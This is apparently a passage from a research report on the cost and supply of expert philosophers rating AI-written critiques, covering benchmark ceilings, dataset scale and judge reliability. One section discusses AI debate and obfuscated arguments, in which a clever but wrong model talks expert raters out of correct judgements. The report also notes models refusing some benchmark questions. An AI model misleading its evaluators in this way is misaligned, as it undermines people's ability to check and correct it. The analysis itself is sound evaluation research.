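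The process becomes circular if the developer removes the human ratings. Suppose a judge misjudges 20 per cent of critiques, and a developer uses its verdicts as the answer key for a new test. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes will score 100 per cent, while a model that is right about every critique will score 80 per cent. The next judge will also learn the mistakes if it is trained on these verdicts. Having the judge label another 100,000 critiques won't help, because the new labels contain no expert opinion beyond the few hundred ratings the judge started with.

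Using different models to write, choose and score is better than using one model for all three, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. The nine model judges described earlier made many of the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues trained their model in an almost completely closed loop, in which models wrote the rubrics and a copy of the model in training did the scoring. The evidence that the training worked came from the experts who compared the finished plans. A philosophy project could run a similar expert check at modest cost. Before training, it could set aside a random sample of positions that no model has helped to choose. After training, philosophers could rate critiques of those positions by the original and trained models, without knowing which model wrote each critique. Having two philosophers rate each of 200 critiques, at 15 minutes a rating, would take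 100 hours and cost $10,000 at $100 an hour, before any supplier's fee.

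## Whether expert annotation can keep pace with demand

A handful of philosophers could rate 200 critiques twice in a few weeks, but developers may want far more ratings. Training can use hundreds of thousands of judgements. Evaluation needs fewer, but developers have to keep replacing the test items as models improve and old items leak. As models get better at philosophy, developers also need raters who can still tell when a strong model is wrong.

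### How large other datasets are

In 2020, OpenAI researchers released 64,832 comparisons between summaries, mostly of online posts. Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons between chatbot replies in 2022. In 2023, Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not publish them. Most of this annotation required no specialist training.

Recent datasets that rely on specialists are usually smaller. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, which includes programming and science questions, has just over 40,000 comparisons. The table adds some of the expert datasets described earlier.

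| Dataset | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons |
| IBM's short arguments | 2020 | about 305,000 yes-or-no answers |
| Anthropic's chatbot replies | 2022 | about 170,000 comparisons |
| Meta's data for Llama 2 | 2023 | about 1.4 million comparisons |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | over 40,000 comparisons |
| HealthBench | 2025 | 48,562 criteria |
| MoReBench | 2025 | 23,018 criteria |
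| LePhilBench | 2026 | 9,240 labels |
| LMCA | 2026 | 2,140 ratings |

The units differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. A crowd worker can say yes or no to a one-sentence argument in seconds, while an LMCA rater reads two texts and gives seven scores. Companies also rarely publish the data they currently train on, so they probably buy much more than the table shows.

Experts can produce more comparisons by rating critiques than by comparing them directly. If an expert rates ten critiques of one position, a developer can derive a preference for each of the 45 possible pairs. A hundred thousand ratings, of ten critiques for each of 10,000 positions, would produce 450,000 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because one bad rating affects nine of them, but rating is still efficient.

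### A hundred thousand philosophy ratings

A dataset of 100,000 ratings would be larger than OpenAI's summary data and smaller than Anthropic's. At 15 minutes each, the ratings would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. At $100 an hour, the raters' pay would be $2.5 million. At the worked budget's price of about $97 per usable rating, which includes writing, checking and a supplier's share, the total would be about $9.7 million.

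Fifteen minutes may be an overestimate or an underestimate. Cooper and colleagues report an average of 5 to 15 minutes when the position and critique are both short, and longer texts take more time. At five minutes each, the job would take about 8,300 hours, and at half an hour each it would take 50,000.

The United States alone has enough philosophers to meet this demand. American universities awarded 438 doctorates in philosophy in 2024 and 1,692 from 2021 to 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*. If all 1,692 graduates took part, each would need to work about 15 hours.

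Academic philosophers are harder to count. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 27,300 university-level teachers of philosophy and religion in 2024, while Wagedex's *Philosophy and Religion Teachers, Postsecondary Salary* gives 20,460 jobs for May 2025. Both sites take their figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which probably counts jobs differently in its forecasts and its wage survey. The occupation also includes theology teachers, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. If half of the people counted teach philosophy, there are between 10,000 and 14,000 academic philosophers. If one in 20 joined the project, it would have at least 500 raters, each working 50 hours, or about an hour a week for a year.

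The pay would attract some of them. Wagedex puts the occupation's median salary at $80,260, or about $45 an hour for an 1,800-hour year. Qualified people also work outside universities. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Field of degree*, only 14 per cent of workers with a degree in philosophy or religion had jobs in education in 2022, and another 11 per cent worked in law. Many of the rest probably have only a bachelor's degree, though some might still be good raters.

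The table shows what happens if demand grows while the number of raters stays at 500.

| Ratings | Hours | Working years | Pay at $100 an hour | Hours per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 14 | $2.5 million | 50 |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 139 | $25 million | 500 |
| 10 million | 2.5 million | 1,389 | $250 million | 5,000 |

A million ratings would take 500 people working demanding part-time jobs. Ten million would take nearly 1,400 people working full time, or at least a tenth of the estimated number of American philosophy teachers. The supply of experts is unlikely to grow enough to meet that demand. O*NET OnLine projects 27,500 university-level teachers of philosophy and religion in 2034, only 200 more than in 2024. Philosophy and religious studies together produced 612 doctorates in 2024, down from 773, the highest figure in the National Center for Science and Engineering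 Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*, which covers selected years since 1994.

Projects could run out of specialists much sooner. If only 25 of the 500 raters knew enough decision theory to judge a technical argument about it, they would have to do all the ratings on that subject, and 100,000 ratings would take each of them 1,000 hours.

### Whether agreement runs out first

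LMCA's raters had a detailed rubric, and most of them worked together. A project with 500 philosophers could use the same rubric, but it could not give them years of shared conversation. In the pilot study of online debate arguments, Krippendorff's alpha among experts was 0.44. If the 500 philosophers agreed no better than that, and alpha is close to the reliability of one rating, the highest possible correlation with a single rating would be √0.44, or about 0.66, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.85 for LMCA.

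By the Spearman–Brown formula, the developer would need 3.3 of these ratings to match the reliability of 0.72 implied by LMCA's ceiling. The 100,000 ratings would then be equivalent to about 31,000 of LMCA's. The comparison is rough because the pilot used different texts, a different rubric and a three-point scale, but it shows that a large project could easily lose much of the value it paid for.

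Differences between schools of thought are a bigger problem, because extra ratings don't remove them. If 70 per cent of the recruits distrust arguments from intuition, a model trained on average scores will give those arguments low scores because of who was recruited, whatever the arguments' merits. Disagreement will therefore probably limit a project of 100,000 ratings before a shortage of people or money does. Better training and clearer texts would help, but more money won't lead philosophers to accept a view they have considered and rejected.

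### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Evaluation requires far fewer ratings, and the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) shows how quickly developers may need new ones. Its scale runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100, but rater noise limits LMCA to about 85. With weights of 60 per cent for LMCA and 20 per cent each for ACCoRD and DTBench, Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

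Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 (margin of error 2.1), which was 17.4 points below the ceiling. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later, so the best current model may well be closer.

Fable 5 scores 98 per cent on DTBench, or about 97 on a scale where guessing scores zero, so a perfect score would add less than one point to the index. Nearly all the remaining room for improvement is in LMCA and ACCoRD.

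Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the straight-line rise in scores since late 2024 was flattening. Their loose estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027 rests on less than two years of results, and refusals, among other things, complicate some scores. GPT-4 refused to answer fully on 18 per cent of ACCoRD, and Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. But any steady rise must stop at the maximum score, and the team already plan to add new tests, retire saturated ones and perhaps change the weights.

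Cooper and colleagues have two ways to keep LMCA useful. More ratings of the existing critiques would raise the ceiling by reducing noise, and harder critiques would expose mistakes that the current ones miss. In their 2025 draft, they said they would probably do both.

A developer could afford a new test of 1,500 critiques every year. Four expert ratings for each critique would take 1,500 hours, less than one person's working year, and cost $150,000 in pay. For a model whose ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.75, the margin of error on that correlation would be about 0.02, compared with 0.04 for 500 critiques and 0.06 for 200, if the critiques are independent.

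The present team would struggle to replace the whole LMCA dataset. LMCA gained 510 critiques between September 2025 and August 2026, so replacing all 1,461 at that rate would take more than two and a half years. The team may eventually have to replace them, because each new user makes a leak more likely. Dhoot and colleagues, for example, used 763 human-written critiques of 287 positions.

New items also have to be hard enough. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the traditional reasoning test as a text-only task that human experts can do within several hours, with easily graded answers. It argues that this design no longer works and that designers must give up at least one of these features, which takes more time and money. LMCA largely follows the traditional design. The judgements are difficult for the experts, but once they are made, a program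 can grade a model by comparing numbers.

Epoch AI suggests evaluating AI through contests and professions where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Researchers could run an equivalent test in philosophy by submitting AI-written papers to journals, with the editors' consent. But referees often disagree, so one acceptance would prove little. A test with hundreds of papers would take up much of the time that referees now give to human authors.

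### When the model judges better than the rater

Expert ratings become less useful for comparing models once the models' errors are much smaller than the experts'. Suppose an expert's typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.15, Model C's is 0.05 and Model D's is 0.04. If the errors are independent, the average squared difference between a model's score and the expert's is the sum of their squared typical errors, which is 0.025 for Model C and 0.0241 for Model D.

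| Judge | Squared error against the true scores | Squared error against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.0025 | 0.0250 |
| Model D | 0.0016 | 0.0241 |
| Perfect judge | 0 | 0.0225 |

Model D's true squared error is 36 per cent lower than Model C's, but measured against the expert's ratings, it appears only 4 per cent lower. If the errors follow bell curves, the developer needs about 1,800 critiques, more than LMCA contains, before the expected difference exceeds the 95 per cent margin of error. With perfect ratings, the developer would need only about 80.

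Bias in the expert's ratings can reverse the ranking of two judges, while random errors only hide the difference between them. Suppose the expert also underrates one type of critique by 0.2, and this type makes up a quarter of the test. A perfect judge's squared error against the expert rises by 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01, to 0.0325. A version of Model C that has learned the same bias stays at 0.0250, so it scores better than the perfect judge. Adding more critiques would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

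In a 2025 comparison by Cooper and colleagues, GPT-5 was already close to the least accurate human expert at rating critiques. On the 23 critiques that all six experts rated, the experts' first ratings were between 0.064 and 0.149 from their final average, while GPT-5's were 0.153 away. The experts were much better than GPT-5 at ranking critiques. Across the whole sample of 52, their first ratings had a ranking error between 0.007 and 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5, although the margins of error were wide. The team concluded that the best models were "beginning to get close to expert performance", and models have improved since.

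An expert can still be useful after a model overtakes them, because it is often easier to recognise a flaw once it has been pointed out than to find it. Developers could therefore have experts review their largest disagreements with a strong model, along with the model's reasons, and count a correction only when the expert can explain it.

This resembles a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack. But a system may be able to make an argument so long and tangled that neither its opponent nor the judge can find the mistake. Cooper and colleagues think these obfuscated arguments are at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they included the clarity score in LMCA. Philosophers who lose track of an argument have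 no test comparable to running a piece of code, so a clever but wrong model could talk them out of correct ratings.

### Whether a few hundred ratings are enough

Developers may never need 100,000 ratings. In the Qwen experiment, 262 ratings halved the model's ranking error, apparently because the model could already distinguish many good critiques from bad ones.

Before buying a huge dataset, a developer could train copies of a model on 50, 100, 200 and 400 ratings, then plot each copy's error on unseen critiques. If the curve flattens after 200, expanding to 100,000 ratings of the same kind would be wasteful. If it keeps falling, the developer can estimate how much the next thousand would help.

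But Qwen improved mostly at rejecting bad critiques, and it may need many more examples to distinguish a good objection from an excellent one. Developers would also still need new ratings for evaluation, since a test can quickly become too easy for a model that needs only 262 ratings to learn the task.

### Harder tasks

Another view is that demand for experts will keep growing because each improvement in AI creates a need for harder tests. Recent results outside philosophy support this view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. The best model listed scored 50.6 per cent on the tax test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Surge sells expert data, so it has a reason to publish tests that models fail, but Epoch AI's results also show models falling short.

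These tests require more expert work per item. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 specialist data firms helped to produce just 206 tasks. In philosophy, the equivalent might be judging a whole paper. If three philosophers each spent six hours on each of 1,000 papers, they would produce only 3,000 judgements but work 18,000 hours, not far short of the 25,000 hours in the scenario above. So the number of ratings can fall while the demand for experts' time stays about the same.

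It is less clear that anyone would pay for philosophers' time on this scale. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance. Their list includes alignment but not philosophy, so growing demand for experts in the fields they chose does not show that demand for philosophers will grow too.

### Making philosophy checkable

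A third possibility is to make more of philosophy checkable, so that developers rely less on ratings. The philosopher Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are trying to do this with Pensatura, an AI system that researches sources, develops arguments, considers objections and combines the results into an answer. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a working prototype, which so far covers philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give a system that helped design its own safety tests.

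Pensatura records each argument with its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. Later work can challenge a premise or that claim. It also records rival interpretations of a source, and separates what an author argued from later improvements. Where Pensatura can express an argument in formal logic, it uses Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

Both critics already accept that the conclusion of the Aunt Dahlia argument follows from its premises, so confirming this in Lean would not resolve their disagreement. They disagree about which premise makes a moral claim, and Lean could settle that only after someone had defined "moral claim" precisely, which is the difficult part. The explicit record might help more, because each critic would have to say which premise they reject. A rater could then judge a narrower question, and experts usually agree more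 on narrower questions.

The strength of a valid argument depends on its premises. If an argument has five independent premises and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59 per cent. For a philosopher who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, it is 33 per cent. The proof assistant Lean would verify that the argument is valid in both cases, but someone would still have to judge the premises.

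Clay asks philosophers to help define success for such a system, so the project still depends on expert judgement. Justin Weinberg, who published the article on Daily Nous, doubts that philosophy's purpose is to supply answers. If he is right, a system could produce perfectly documented answers and still leave out much of what makes philosophy valuable.

Systems like this could also give experts more work to judge. Strohmaier predicts that philosophy will become capital-intensive, because a developer who spends more on computing can always explore more counterexamples and more ways of combining views. Clay reports that Pensatura already uses about 2 billion tokens a day and expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Most of that is intermediate work that nobody has to read. But if one token in 10,000 ended up in a finished argument, current usage would produce about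 150,000 words of finished argument a day, which would take one person ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. At 200 billion tokens a day, the same share would take 1,000 hours a day to read and would use up the 25,000 hours in the rating scenario in 25 days.
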